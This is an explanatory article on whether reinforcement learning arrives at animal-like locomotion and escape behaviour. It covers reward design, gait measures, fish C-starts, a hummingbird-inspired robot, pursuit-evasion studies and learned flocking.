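# Whether reinforcement learning arrives at natural movement: rewards, gaits and escape strategies

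## Rewards, policies and how resemblance to animals is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Engineers have applied it to legged machines for more than two decades, and biologists now use the same methods to study why animals move as they do. The designer specifies what counts as success, such as forward speed at low effort, but not the movement itself. Through a very large number of attempts, the program finds some way to succeed.

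Reinforcement learning sometimes produces movement that resembles an animal's. A simulated fish bends into the C shape with which real fish begin an escape, or a four-legged robot walks at low speed and trots at a higher one. It can also produce movement that does not look natural. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used simulated humanoid that, when rewarded for moving forward, often glides along with its joints vibrating at high frequency. To explain why these results differ, and what a match with an animal reveals about the goal behind either movement, we need to know how the learning works and what counts as a match.

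### How a movement becomes a learning problem

For a four-legged robot learning to move forward at 1 m/s, the state is the position and velocity of every link in its body, plus the shape of the ground if it isn't flat. The sensors measure only part of this, with noise, so designers usually give the learner a short history of readings. The action is what the learner chooses at each step. On a robot, this is commonly a target angle for every joint, updated about 50 times a second, and a simple spring-like controller converts the gap between target and actual angle into motor torque. In a musculoskeletal model, a simulated skeleton moved by simulated muscles, the action is a set of muscle excitations. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from the sensed state. It is usually a small neural network, typically with fewer than 10 million parameters according to *Advances, challenges, and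 opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026).

The learner receives a reward after each action. Ha and colleagues give the common form as a weighted sum, r = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …. One term might reward holding the commanded speed, while others penalise joint torque, mechanical power or abrupt changes of action. The designer chooses the terms and weights, and there is no general rule for doing so. A popular speed term is exp(−c·e²), where e is the speed error. With c = 4, a robot moving at exactly the commanded speed receives 1 per step, and a robot half a metre per second off receives 0.37.

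The learner maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching it sooner is slightly better. The factor also limits how far ahead consequences matter to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of two seconds, or about two walking strides. A fall five seconds away counts for only 8 per cent of its full weight.

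The robot practices in episodes, each of which begins from some starting posture and ends after a fixed time or when a stopping rule applies, typically because the robot has fallen. No reward arrives after the end, so the stopping rule is part of the reward specification even though it is not in the weighted sum. If an upright robot collects positive reward at every step, it loses all later reward by falling. Falling early gives the highest total, however, if the penalties outweigh the positive rewards.

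Policy-gradient methods train a policy that is partly random, so the robot pushes off a little harder on one attempt and a little later on the next. The algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it expected, and adjusts the network to make actions with better-than-expected results more probable. The return over a whole episode is a noisy measure of any single action, because a good push-off can occur during a clumsy run. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second function, the critic, to predict the return from each state; the policy is the actor. The correction for a single action is then δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the new state, minus its prediction for the old one. If a harder push-off leads to a state with a high enough predicted return, δ is positive and the algorithm makes that push more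 probable, without waiting for the episode to end. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most popular algorithm for legged robots, also limits how much one update can change the policy. All these methods work by small improvements, so they can stop at a local optimum, a movement that no small change improves although a better one exists.

Nearly all of the practice happens in a simulator. Ha and colleagues cite one that produces close to a million state transitions per second; if each transition covers a fiftieth of a second, the learner gets more than five hours of practice every second. Moving the result onto a real robot takes further work, because motors lag and feet deform in ways the simulator leaves out. Engineers measure the real motors and build those measurements into the simulation. They also vary mass, friction, motor strength and delays at random during training so that the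 policy tolerates errors in all of them. Frey and colleagues note that this randomisation produces an average solution that isn't the best one for any particular robot. This matters for comparisons with animals, because a robot's gait may be a compromise across thousands of slightly different bodies, whereas an animal practises only in its own.

### Why anyone expects a match with animals

Animal movement is also a product of selection. Evolution over generations and practice over a lifetime both tend to keep what works under the gravity, friction and fluid forces that a good simulator reproduces. If only a few ways of moving score well on a task, two searches that share little except the physics and the goal should arrive at similar movements. For human walking, the leading candidate for that goal is saving energy. *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek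 and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that energy efficiency partly drives how people walk, as well as earlier simulations that reproduced ordinary walking by minimising energy with other optimisation methods. The classic animal evidence for the same idea comes from horses.

The argument has gaps. Evolution shapes the body along with its control, whereas a robot's learner has to work with the body it is given. Natural selection also acts on survival and offspring, which no walking reward includes. Some features of animal movement may never have been selected for. Primates, for instance, take long strides for the length of their legs. *A new look at the Dynamic Similarity Hypothesis* (Raichlen, Pontzer and Shapiro, 2013) traced this to the mass of the lower limb. A leg that is heavy towards the foot swings slowly, like a longer pendulum, and a slow swing makes a long stride. Selection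 may have favoured the long stride itself, or it may equally have favoured strong grasping hands and feet, with the stride as a by-product. A learner in a primate-shaped body could reproduce the stride in either case, so a match would not show which trait selection had favoured.

### Three meanings of "converge"

Researchers use the word "converge" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from sliding between them.

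A training run converges when its return stops rising and its behaviour stops changing. In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) report that a very simple two-legged model settled into a stable gait after about 500,000 training steps. Convergence means that one search, from one starting point, can find no more improvements.

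Independent runs converge when they reach the same behaviour from different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's chance events. Runs often do not converge. In a test of the simulation platform *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced matching learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied substantially. The matching curves show that the software is deterministic, so only the runs with different seeds help show whether the task has one solution.

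Training runs can also agree on how one part of the body moves and differ on another. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a musculoskeletal sprinter from five seeds. All five covered 98 to 101 m in 10 seconds, and their hips moved similarly and symmetrically. Arm movement varied from seed to seed, with a pronounced swing in a few runs. The suggested explanation is that the upper body contributes less to the reward. When different movements earn nearly the same reward, which one a run learns depends on chance, so any claim that runs agree should specify which joints are meant.

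Learned movement converges on animal movement when measurements of the two agree. This is the sense at issue here, and it presupposes the other two. A policy that is still changing has no definite gait to compare, and if ten seeds give ten different gaits, a match with one of them may be luck. For example, Schumacher and colleagues plot the joint angles of the most human-like checkpoint (a saved stage of training) from ten seeds. Those curves show that training with their reward can produce a human-like walk. Judging how often it does requires averages over all the seeds, which they report when comparing versions of the reward. Agreement between runs does not guarantee agreement with animals, since every seed may settle on a gait that no animal uses.

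### The measures

The simplest description of a gait is its footfall sequence. *16 Ways to Gallop* (2025) describes a four-legged gait with eight numbers, the times at which each foot touches down and lifts off, as percentages of the stride. A gait diagram shows the same data with one row per foot and a black bar whenever that foot is on the ground. The length of a bar as a share of the stride is the duty factor. *The running kinematics of free-roaming giraffes* reports duty factors of 0.39 for the forelimbs and 0.38 for the hindlimbs of a giraffe running at 4.88 m/s. The order of the footfalls distinguishes gaits that look alike at full speed, such as the transverse gallop, in which the front and hind pairs lead with the same side, and the rotary gallop, in which they lead with opposite sides.

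Speeds need a correction for size before anyone can compare two bodies. The standard correction is the Froude number,

Fr = v²/(g·h),

where v is forward speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. For a person who walks at 1.2 m/s with hips 0.9 m above the ground, this gives 1.44/(9.81 × 0.9), or about 0.16. A robot with hips at 0.45 m reaches the same Froude number at about 0.85 m/s. William Froude devised the number to compare ships of different sizes, and the zoologist R. McNeill Alexander later used it to estimate the speeds of dinosaurs from their footprints, as *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* recounts. In walking, the body travels along an arc over the planted foot, and the Froude number is the ratio between the force needed to hold it on that arc and its weight. Above 1, gravity is too weak to hold it there and walking becomes impossible. For an average adult on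 Earth the limit is about 10 km/h.

Alexander's dynamic similarity hypothesis holds that animals of different sizes move in the same way, apart from scale, when their Froude numbers are equal. This is a useful first approximation, but it has known exceptions. Primates take long strides, and Raichlen and colleagues found that people with 0.75 kg strapped to each ankle took longer strides at a given Froude number. Lees, Gardiner and colleagues (2016), in *Locomotor preferences in terrestrial vertebrates*, measured 112 species of birds and mammals and found that larger ones choose to walk at lower Froude numbers. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* adds that top speed does not rise steadily with body size, although equal Froude numbers would require it to. Matching Froude numbers therefore gives a fair speed for comparing a robot with an animal, but does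 not establish whether their gaits match. A robot with heavy feet may stride differently from a dog for the same reason that a chimpanzee does.

Cost of transport is the energy a body uses per unit of weight and distance. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes it as |P|/(m·g·v), average power divided by mass, gravity and speed. A learned trot in that work had a cost of transport of 1.09 at 0.5 m/s, which for a 12 kg robot would mean about 64 watts. The robot's power is calculated as joint torque multiplied by joint velocity, so a bent knee that bears a load without moving adds nothing to the total, although a muscle in the same position would use energy. Physiologists usually measure an animal's cost of transport from the oxygen it breathes, which gives roughly 0.34 for a person at a comfortable walk. Because the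 two figures measure different kinds of energy, it is safer to compare patterns, such as which gait has the lowest cost of transport at which Froude number.

Stride variability is the spread of stride times or stride lengths around their mean, usually given as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Living walkers always show some, but a simulated walker with a fixed policy on perfectly flat ground may show almost none. The measure therefore means little unless the simulation includes noise or uneven terrain.

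Joint angles allow a finer comparison. Researchers divide the movement into gait cycles, each running from one landing of a foot to its next, and plot hip, knee and ankle angles against the percentage of the cycle. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares these curves for a biped robot with a learned gait to human ones. Some of the curves had the human shape, but around the middle of the cycle the robot's foot pointed slightly downwards, unlike a human foot. Schumacher and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number, the "experimental match", which is the share of the gait cycle during which the average simulated curve lies within one standard deviation of the human data.

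If the band reflects normally distributed differences between people, about 68 per cent of them fall inside it at any given moment, so a real person drawn from the sample would score around 0.68, not 1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that a curve of the right shape can score badly if it sits a few degrees too high. Because they average over both legs and all cycles before comparing, a limp or an irregular rhythm could also not show up in the score.

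The last measure is ground reaction force, the push of the ground on the foot, which a force plate records in the laboratory and a simulator computes directly. In human walking, the vertical force peaks twice in each step, once after landing and once at push-off. It dips between the peaks as the body passes over the leg, because some of the body's weight is needed to keep it moving along an arc. For a stiff-legged walker at a Froude number of 0.16, that share is 16 per cent, so the ground carries only the other 84 per cent. Running produces a single peak. Measuring this force can reveal failures that an observer watching the legs can miss. One of the models that Schumacher and colleagues trained, which had 80 muscles, walked in a regular cycle but lacked the double peak.

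### Why a lifelike video is weak evidence

A video shows positions but not forces or effort. Two simulated walkers can look the same even if the muscles of one pull against each other at every joint and use far more energy. Viewers also accept a movement as a gallop without checking the order in which the feet land, and they see only the clip somebody chose to post, which may come from the best of many random seeds.

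The word "natural" in a paper's abstract calls for the same caution. Liu and Lau describe their humanoid's gait as natural based on how closely it matches a simplified model of their own, a single mass on two springy legs. Across five signals from the pelvis and feet, its error against this model was on average 44.4 per cent lower than that of a humanoid trained on speed alone. They didn't compare it with human walkers, so the result doesn't establish whether it moves more like a person.

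Video is good evidence when it is measured. Lees and colleagues took their limb data from internet videos of animals weighing 0.61 to 5,400 kg. The giraffe study used drone footage, filmed after the drone's speed estimates had been checked against a person running on a treadmill.

### Reward alone, or recorded motion as well

Reinforcement learning can produce a lifelike gait in two main ways, and only the first, reward-only learning, can test whether natural movement emerges by itself. Its reward depends on things like speed, effort, impact and falling, and includes no example of how an animal moves. In imitation learning, the reward also depends on how closely the movement matches a reference motion, usually a motion-capture recording of a person or a dog that engineers have fitted to the robot's proportions. Some versions compare poses moment by moment. Others train a second network to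 distinguish recorded snippets of motion from the policy's, and reward the policy when the network classifies its snippets as recorded.

Reward-only learning often takes long rounds of adjusting reward terms and weights. Frey and colleagues list easier tuning and better social acceptance among the benefits of copying human or animal motion. But when a robot is rewarded for matching a dog's recorded motion, the resemblance is built into the reward. The robot's success shows that its body can trot like the recorded dog, but explains very little about why dogs trot that way.

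Designers can also build in knowledge of animals less openly, by requiring left-right symmetry, rewarding each foot for its time in the air, or adding a rhythmic signal that already suggests a trot. Each of these specifies part of the gait in advance. The study by Schumacher and colleagues is a borderline case. Their learners never saw a human trajectory during training, but the researchers chose the four fixed weights in the reward by checking the resulting gaits against human data. They then used the same weights for all four of their body models. Four numbers cannot encode how a knee angle changes through a whole stride, so most of the resemblance still has to come from the reward terms and the body. But the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the weights had been fixed before anyone had looked at a human gait.

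## Escape from a predator

Escape is a good first test of whether reinforcement learning arrives at the way animals move. It lasts a fraction of a second, and biologists have filmed it in detail in the larvae of the zebrafish, a small freshwater species common in laboratories. Its purpose is also fairly clear, and a designer can state the goal in a few words, such as getting as far away as possible in a tenth of a second.

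### The C-start in living fish

A startled fish larva curls its body into a C and then unfurls it, pushing water backwards, which drives the fish forwards. Biologists call this the C-start and divide it into the bend, the unfolding and a third stage in which the fish either keeps swimming or coasts.

Voesenek, Pieters and colleagues (2019), in *Reorientation and propulsion in fast-starting zebrafish larvae*, measured 33 C-starts by larvae about 4.2 mm long, five days after fertilisation. They startled the fish by moving a horse hair towards them, filmed them with five cameras at 2,200 frames per second and reconstructed the movement in three dimensions. The bend took up about half of the first two stages but moved the fish very little. Most of the acceleration came during the unfolding, when the fish travelled between 3 and 21 times as far as it had during the bend. In the start described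 in most detail, the larva changed direction by 83 degrees and reached 0.15 m/s, or about 36 body lengths per second.

The bend mainly steers the fish. Larvae that curled up more turned further (a correlation of 0.83) but left only a little faster (0.38). Speed depended more on how long the first two stages took, and larvae that completed them in less time were moving faster at the end of them (−0.77). Voesenek and colleagues suggest that larvae may therefore be able to control direction and speed separately. The horizontal turns ranged from 4 to 103 degrees. The researchers left the third stage out of the analysis because it varies so much from one start to the next.

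### The C-start as an optimum

In *C-start*, Gazzola, Van Rees and Koumoutsakos (2012) asked whether any other movement would carry a larva further. They used evolutionary optimisation, not reinforcement learning. The computer simulates a batch of complete movements, ranks them by distance travelled and draws the next batch around the best. Each movement is fixed in advance, so the simulated fish cannot react to the water during its escape.

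The body had the outline of a 4.4 mm larva, and its curvature followed a formula:

κ(s,t) = B(s) + K(s)·sin[2π(t/T − τ(s)) + φ]

Here s is the position along the body and t is time. B is a one-sided bend, and K is the strength of a wave that travels towards the tail. T is the swimming period of 44 milliseconds, τ is the delay of the wave at each point along the body, and φ is its phase. The movement has two prescribed stages. The body first moves from straight into the shape that B and K define, and then the bend fades while the wave continues. The search could vary eight numbers: three values of B, three of K, the delay at the tail and the phase. The relative duration of the two stages and a curvature limit of 2π/L, where L is the body length, came from observations of real larvae. A body bent evenly at this limit would form a full circle.

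The simulated flow had a Reynolds number of 550. This number measures the effects of inertia relative to those of viscosity, and at 550 both matter, so the fish can glide only briefly.

The best movement was a C-start. The fish's body shapes agreed well with those in a filmed escape, and it travelled 1.53 body lengths in a two-dimensional simulation and 1.25 in a three-dimensional one, in about 119 milliseconds. In three dimensions, the fish reached 23 body lengths per second once it was swimming, within the 14 to 24 that biologists have measured, but it reached 14 during the unfolding stroke, twice the speed of real larvae.

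The simulations also show why the C works. The bent body encloses a large volume of water and accelerates it backwards as it unfolds. A sharper bend encloses more water. When Gazzola and colleagues raised the curvature 10 per cent above the optimum they had found within the limit, the fish went about 1 per cent further in two dimensions and 4.5 per cent further in three. Even sharper bends gave no further gain in two dimensions, because more of the speed went sideways.

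Larvae therefore seem to stop slightly short of the bend that would take them furthest. Their bodies may not allow more, or distance may not be all that matters to them. Gazzola and colleagues caution that the observed limit may not reflect the mechanics of the larva's body. Their conclusion that C-starts maximise escape distance covers only the movements that the formula can describe. Those movements always continue into swimming, so the search could not have found a fish that bends, pushes off and then glides.

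### A learned escape on an energy budget

Mandralis, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Learning swimming escape patterns for larval fish under energy constraints*, used reinforcement learning to remove that restriction. They kept the 4.4 mm body, the two-dimensional water and the Reynolds number of 550, but let a policy choose the movement one action at a time. Each action consisted of nine numbers: three values for the one-sided bend, three for the wave, the delay at the tail, the phase, and the duration of the change, between 22 and 44 milliseconds. The policy's inputs were the fish's position, orientation, velocity and remaining energy, along with the last two actions. The fish could bend, swim or hold still in any order.

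The only reward was the fish's distance from its starting point at the end of the escape. Each simulated escape lasted at most 119 milliseconds, the same as the optimised C-start. It ended early if the fish used up its energy budget, which Mandralis and colleagues measured as the work the body did on the water. They included this limit because the muscles that power an escape tire quickly. The budget varied at random from one escape to the next, from a third to three times the energy that the C-start had used. Training took about 150,000 simulated escapes and produced one policy that could work with any budget in this range.

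The trained fish bent into a C, unfurled and then coasted, moving its tail again only when it had lost most of its speed. This burst-coast swimming took it further than the C-start did on the same energy, with a higher peak acceleration (13.5 times gravity against 9.4). But the trained fish spent longer on a deeper bend, so it was behind the C-start at first and overtook it later.

Coasting saves energy because a fish that beats its tail meets much more drag than one that holds its body still. Above a Reynolds number of about 200, the drag on a gliding fish can be as little as a quarter of that on a swimming one, according to earlier work cited by Mandralis and colleagues. In the C-start, the fish kept using energy to swim against this higher drag, whereas in the learned escape it used most of its energy in one push, when it was still slow, and very little afterwards.

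At every energy budget, the fish made a C-bend, glided and finished with a bout of swimming. Larger budgets produced faster and sharper bends. Once the bend could get no sharper, the fish used the remaining energy for small tail movements during the glide, and each extra unit of energy added less distance.

To find where coasting stops saving energy, Mandralis and colleagues then replayed the learned movement and the C-start in fluids from a tenth to five times as viscous as the original. The learned movement carried the swimmer farther per unit of energy than the C-start at Reynolds numbers above about 50, but less far below that. The result is consistent with earlier theory by Daniel Weihs, which put the transition between 20 and 200. It also fits a change that biologists have seen in growing fish, which start out swimming continuously and later switch mostly to burst-coast swimming.

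The Reynolds number of 50 is based on the average speed of the escape, whereas the 550 above is based on the tail-beat period, so the two are not directly comparable. A larva that covers 1.2 body lengths in 119 milliseconds in ordinary water has a speed-based Reynolds number of about 240. The crossover is therefore well away from normal conditions for this larva, near the thickest fluid in the test. The replay compared two fixed movements, and Mandralis and colleagues did not retrain the policy in each fluid, so the result does not show what the best escape would be in a thicker one.

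### How much the set-up contributed

The fish received no reward for bending, so the C-bend is evidence that a C is a good way for this body to accelerate from rest. Other parts of the resemblance owe more to the designers. The curvature still followed the formula that Gazzola and colleagues had used, a one-sided bend plus a travelling wave, so the policy could form a C just by raising the values of the bend, without having to discover that a body can hold such a shape.

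The limit on curvature also came from real zebrafish, and with large budgets the trained fish bent almost exactly as far as it allowed. The depth of the C in those escapes is therefore weak evidence of how far the fish would learn to bend without the limit. The earlier finding that sharper bends carry the fish further suggests that it would bend more.

The fish also received a reward of −10, and the episode ended, if it turned by 90 degrees or more or left a wedge-shaped zone, which stood in for a predator approaching from behind. The tip of the wedge lay a fifth of a body length behind the tail, and its sides opened at 40 degrees. Mandralis and colleagues considered the limit on turning loose enough not to affect the escape much, because a typical zebrafish turns by only about 44 degrees. However, Voesenek and colleagues recorded turns of up to 103 degrees, so some real escapes would have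 incurred the penalty. They also found that larvae use the bend mostly to steer. Because the task rewards distance and punishes large turns, it can show that a C-shaped bend is good for propulsion, but not that it is a good way to choose a direction.

The simulation was also two-dimensional. Gazzola and colleagues had run both two- and three-dimensional simulations, and in three dimensions the best fish bent the rear half of its body less before the push-off and more during it. A burst-coast policy might change similarly in three dimensions. All the escapes that Mandralis and colleagues compared across budgets came from the same trained policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with other random seeds would also produce coasting.

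### Do larvae value urgency?

Larvae perform C-starts even though the learned escape goes further on the same energy. Mandralis and colleagues infer that a larva's "internal reward function" may include urgency, or how quickly it gets away from the starting point, as well as distance. They propose adding urgency to the reward and seeing how the escape changes.

This is plausible, because a larva that is still curling up when the predator strikes gains nothing from a long glide afterwards. Measurements of living fish also partly support it. The learned fish delayed its departure to bend further, but in real larvae the quickest starts also reached the highest speeds, and extra bending added little speed.

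The comparison is weaker than it looks because its C-start was the optimum that Gazzola and colleagues had found, not a recording of a fish. Their search maximized distance without regard to urgency, and the swimmer kept swimming because the formula made it do so. Real larvae sometimes swim on after the first two stages and sometimes coast. To show that they give up distance for speed, researchers would have to measure how often larvae coast, and how much energy they use, in escapes from the same threat.

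The choice of when to measure distance also matters. The C-start leads early, but the burst-coast escape leads at 119 milliseconds, so a reward for distance at an earlier moment could favour the C-start without a separate term for urgency. If predators usually strike within a few tens of milliseconds, selection for distance at the moment of the strike would look just like selection for urgency. The simulations cannot distinguish between these explanations because every training episode used the same time limit.

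### A robotic fish with a two-stage reward

Engineers want fast starts because robotic fish accelerate poorly. In *Agile and Controllable Omnidirectional Fast-start Maneuvers of Robotic Fish*, a paper for the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated robotic fish 32 cm long with six rigid links and five motors. Its policy sets a target angle for each motor 50 times a second. The task is to leave in any chosen direction.

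They split the C-start into turning and accelerating and wrote a reward for each. During the turn, the robot earns

r = w₁(|φₜ₋₁| − |φₜ|),

where φ is the angle between its head and the target direction. As soon as the head crosses that direction, the reward changes to

r = w₂(v·p),

the component of its velocity v along the target direction p. A penalty of w₀ times the squared joint speeds applies throughout, and at the end the robot earns w₃ times the distance it has covered in the right direction. The weights w₀ to w₃ are 0.005, 5, 10 and 10. Huang and colleagues chose them by trial and error.

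The turning rewards add up to w₁ times the total reduction in the angle, however long the turn takes. For a 60-degree turn, this is about 5.2 if the angle is in radians. In the second stage, a robot moving at half a metre per second receives about 5 at every step, if speeds are in metres per second. The reward has no term for haste, but an episode has only 50 steps, so the robot collects much more reward by turning quickly and using the remaining steps to accelerate.

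The trained robot curled up, turned and unfolded. With a target 60 degrees to one side, its forward speed peaked at 1.8 body lengths per second, compared with 0.5 when an earlier controller for a jointed robotic fish was used. Over targets from 15 to 165 degrees, it reached about 1.5 body lengths per second, compared with 0.7 for the earlier controller, and its direction was usually within about 20 degrees of the target. Real fish are far faster. Huang and colleagues cite a peak of 6.25 m/s for northern pike, while the robot's 1.8 body lengths per second is less than 0.6 m/s.

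They also compared the flow around the robot with published images of a bluegill sunfish. Both showed two strong vortices during the turn and three behind the tail during the acceleration. The earlier controller produced weaker vortices in different places. Matching vortices are better evidence than a similar outline because they reflect how the body pushes on the water. However, the comparison was visual and used a few frames, and the robot took about ten times as long as the sunfish to reach the same stage.

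This study is a weaker test than the larval study of whether learning arrives at the C-start. The reward specified the order of the stages, and the policy also received a signal indicating the current stage. The C shape was not in the reward, but a chain of six links that must turn its head quickly has few options other than curling up. Huang and colleagues did not use recorded fish movement, so this isn't imitation learning, but they built much of the biology into the reward by hand. They tested only in the simulator and left transfer to a physical robot for future work, although the same simulator has already produced ordinary swimming policies that worked on a real robotic fish.

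### A hummingbird's escape on a real robot

A hummingbird that sees something loom in front of it pitches up, flies backwards, turns 180 degrees and is hovering again within about 10 wingbeats. Fei, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Extreme Hummingbird Maneuvers on Flapping Wing Robots*, trained a policy to do the same and ran it on a real 12-gram robot with two wings, each driven by its own motor. An ordinary controller kept the robot stable, and the learned policy added commands that briefly destabilised it.

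The robot's goal, taken directly from the bird, was to move back three wing lengths (21 cm) and end up facing the other way. One term of the reward grew as the robot approached that final state and settled there. Others penalised it for facing forwards, for being upside down and for not having moved back far enough. No term specified the path between the two positions.

After 500 training episodes in simulation, the policy worked on the real robot without further training. The robot's escape took 20 wingbeats, or roughly 0.6 seconds, about twice as long as the hummingbird's. Both tipped their bodies towards the direction of escape, turned, and came upright again. But the hummingbird completes its 180-degree turn in four wingbeats, while the robot, which can produce only a weak twisting force around its vertical axis, kept twisting throughout the manoeuvre and rolled and pitched at the same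 time to come upright.

This difference is more informative than the resemblance, because the reward specified the start and end of the movement, so those had to match. The reward left the route between them open, and the policy found one that suited a body with two motors instead of a bird's many wing muscles. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning for other tasks with such robots. For example, in *Learning-based Trajectory Tracking for Bird-inspired Flapping-Wing Robots*, Cai, Sangli and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated bird-sized robot to follow set flight paths, but not to escape.

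### When the pursuer reacts

None of these escapes includes a moving predator. When a pursuer can respond, a longer or faster movement is not always better, because the best escape depends on what the pursuer can do.

Goh, Haustein and Gompper (2025), in *Run-and-Tumble Escape in Pursuit-Evasion Dynamics of Intelligent Active Particles*, studied this with fixed rules and no learning. Their pursuer always steers towards the prey, but it can turn only so sharply. The prey is slower, runs in straight lines and makes sudden turns at random moments, more often when the pursuer is close. Let v be the prey's speed and α the pursuer's speed as a multiple of it. The distance r between them then changes as

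dr/dt = v(cos γ − α cos β),

where γ is the angle between the prey's heading and the line directly away from the pursuer, and β is the angle between the pursuer's heading and the line to the prey. When the pursuer points straight at the prey, cos β is 1. Because α is greater than 1, the gap then shrinks whatever the prey does. The prey can gain ground only while the pursuer is pointing the wrong way, so it has to make the pursuer miss its line or overshoot.

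Goh and colleagues varied when and in which direction the prey turned. Against a pursuer that was only slightly faster and turned poorly, the prey lasted longest by running away with frequent small changes of direction. The pursuer never quite lined up with the prey, and the chase usually lasted more than twice as long as a straight-line chase, in some cases hundreds of times as long. Against a fast pursuer that turned well, the prey did better by waiting until the pursuer was close and then turning sharply back past it. This helped much less, lengthening the chase by anywhere from a few per cent to several tens of per cent.

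Prey are often smaller and more agile than the predators that chase them, and they make sharp, unpredictable turns. Goh and colleagues cite evidence that animals turn towards the threat in up to 10 to 50 per cent of escapes, which can help because the pursuer's momentum makes it hard to follow the turn. But they did not fit their model to recorded chases. The model's prey also turns instantly and without losing speed, which no animal can do, so the model probably makes sharp turns seem more useful than they are.

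Reinforcement learning has produced similar tactics in simulated drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuer with a net and an evader trained against each other in a space of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The evader learned sharp turns, sudden stops and feints, and the pursuer learned to anticipate them. The evader in *AgilePE* (2026) trained by self-play, in which both sides keep learning from their contests. Against a scripted pursuer that flew straight at it, it used a manoeuvre the paper calls "dash-and-flank". Both papers describe the flight paths without comparing them quantitatively with those of animals. They still show that reinforcement learning can produce turns and feints when the designer has not specified either.

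### A contest without a fixed answer

When pursuer and evader both learn, each improvement by one changes what works for the other. Borra, Biferale and colleagues (2021) simulate this in *Reinforcement learning for pursuit and evasion of microswimmers at low Reynolds number*, using two swimmers so small that viscosity dominates. Each senses the other only through disturbances in the water, and cannot tell from these whether its opponent is in a given direction or in exactly the opposite one.

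At every time step, the pursuer received a reward of −1 and the evader +1, until the pursuer came close enough for a capture or time ran out. The pursuer was 1.5 times as fast as the evader and had the same turning radius. The two took turns learning, for 5,000 episodes at a time. The pursuer went first, training against an evader that steered at random.

The pursuer learned to chase without resolving the ambiguity, either by mirroring the evader's turns or by following behind it. The evader then learned to use the flow between them as a defence, to flee in a straight line, or to draw the pursuer into endless circles. Across three separate training experiments, the first two rounds of learning were similar, but the next four varied a good deal. Both sides gained and lost good policies, and in one experiment the evader eventually dominated. Borra and colleagues suspect that imperfect tuning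 or instability in the algorithm caused this variation. Whatever the cause, a strategy from the sixth round of one experiment would be poor evidence of a general solution.

They cautiously compare the learned pursuit with how animals hunt. Mirroring partly resembles the way dragonflies appear to hunt, by keeping the line to the prey at a constant angle in space. Following behind resembles the direct pursuit that bats and some fish seem to use. The match cannot be exact, since those animals know where their prey is. A related theoretical paper, *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026), examines when a chaser should head straight for its target and when it should predict where the target will be.

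Learned hunting has been compared more closely with measured animal behaviour than any of the learned evasion described above. *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (2025) trained a simulated zebrafish larva to catch prey. With each burst of movement during a hunt, the larva cut its distance to the prey by about 15 per cent and roughly halved the error in its direction. This closely matches the pursuit strategy that biologists have measured in real larvae.

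### Learning to flock

Prey can also protect themselves by staying together. Earlier studies of learned flocking often rewarded animals for having neighbours, which nearly specifies the behaviour in advance. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, rewarded only survival. They used reinforcement learning, despite the word "evolve" in the title. Three predators and ten prey learned at the same time in a flat, borderless world. While a predator was touching a prey, the predator received +1 and the prey received −1. Both also received a small penalty for accelerating and turning.

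After 2,000 episodes, the prey moved in groups. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22 to 19 per cent of the size of the world. Alignment, which is 1 when neighbours face the same way and 0.64 when headings are random, rose from a near-random 0.65 to 0.82. In established flocks, it was about 0.96.

Two further tests support this result. Prey trained without predators never began to flock, so the penalty for moving does not explain flocking by itself. When Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, the prey stayed aligned, so they were not just fleeing in the same direction. In a walled space, with a penalty for touching the walls, the prey swirled in a circle, as some fish and insects do.

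The resemblance to real flocks remains loose. Li and colleagues compared the groups with general descriptions of flocking, not with data from a particular species. They also limited each animal's view to its six nearest companions and six nearest opponents, a number they took from a field study of birds. The flocks depended on how far the prey could see, and alignment fell to 0.75 when vision reached only a third of the way across the world.

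The predator's field of view also matters. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) used simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, for both predator and prey. Swarming protected the prey by confusing the predator, but gave no useful protection when the predator could see only the 60 degrees in front of it. When it could see 90 degrees or more, the prey evolved dense swarms. Li and colleagues object that this simulation assumed the confusion effect by making attacks less successful when more prey were in view. In their own simulation, the predators sometimes slowed and hesitated in front of a flock without being programmed to.

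Even when prey appear to defend themselves well, they may survive because of how the simulation is set up. van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) also used an evolutionary method in *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*. They gave prey six built-in tendencies, three for flocking and three for avoiding predators, and evolved the weight of each. They ran five trials against each of four hunting strategies. When predators aimed for the centre of the group, nearly all the prey survived whatever they did, because the centre was usually empty. Predators that attacked the nearest prey were the most dangerous.

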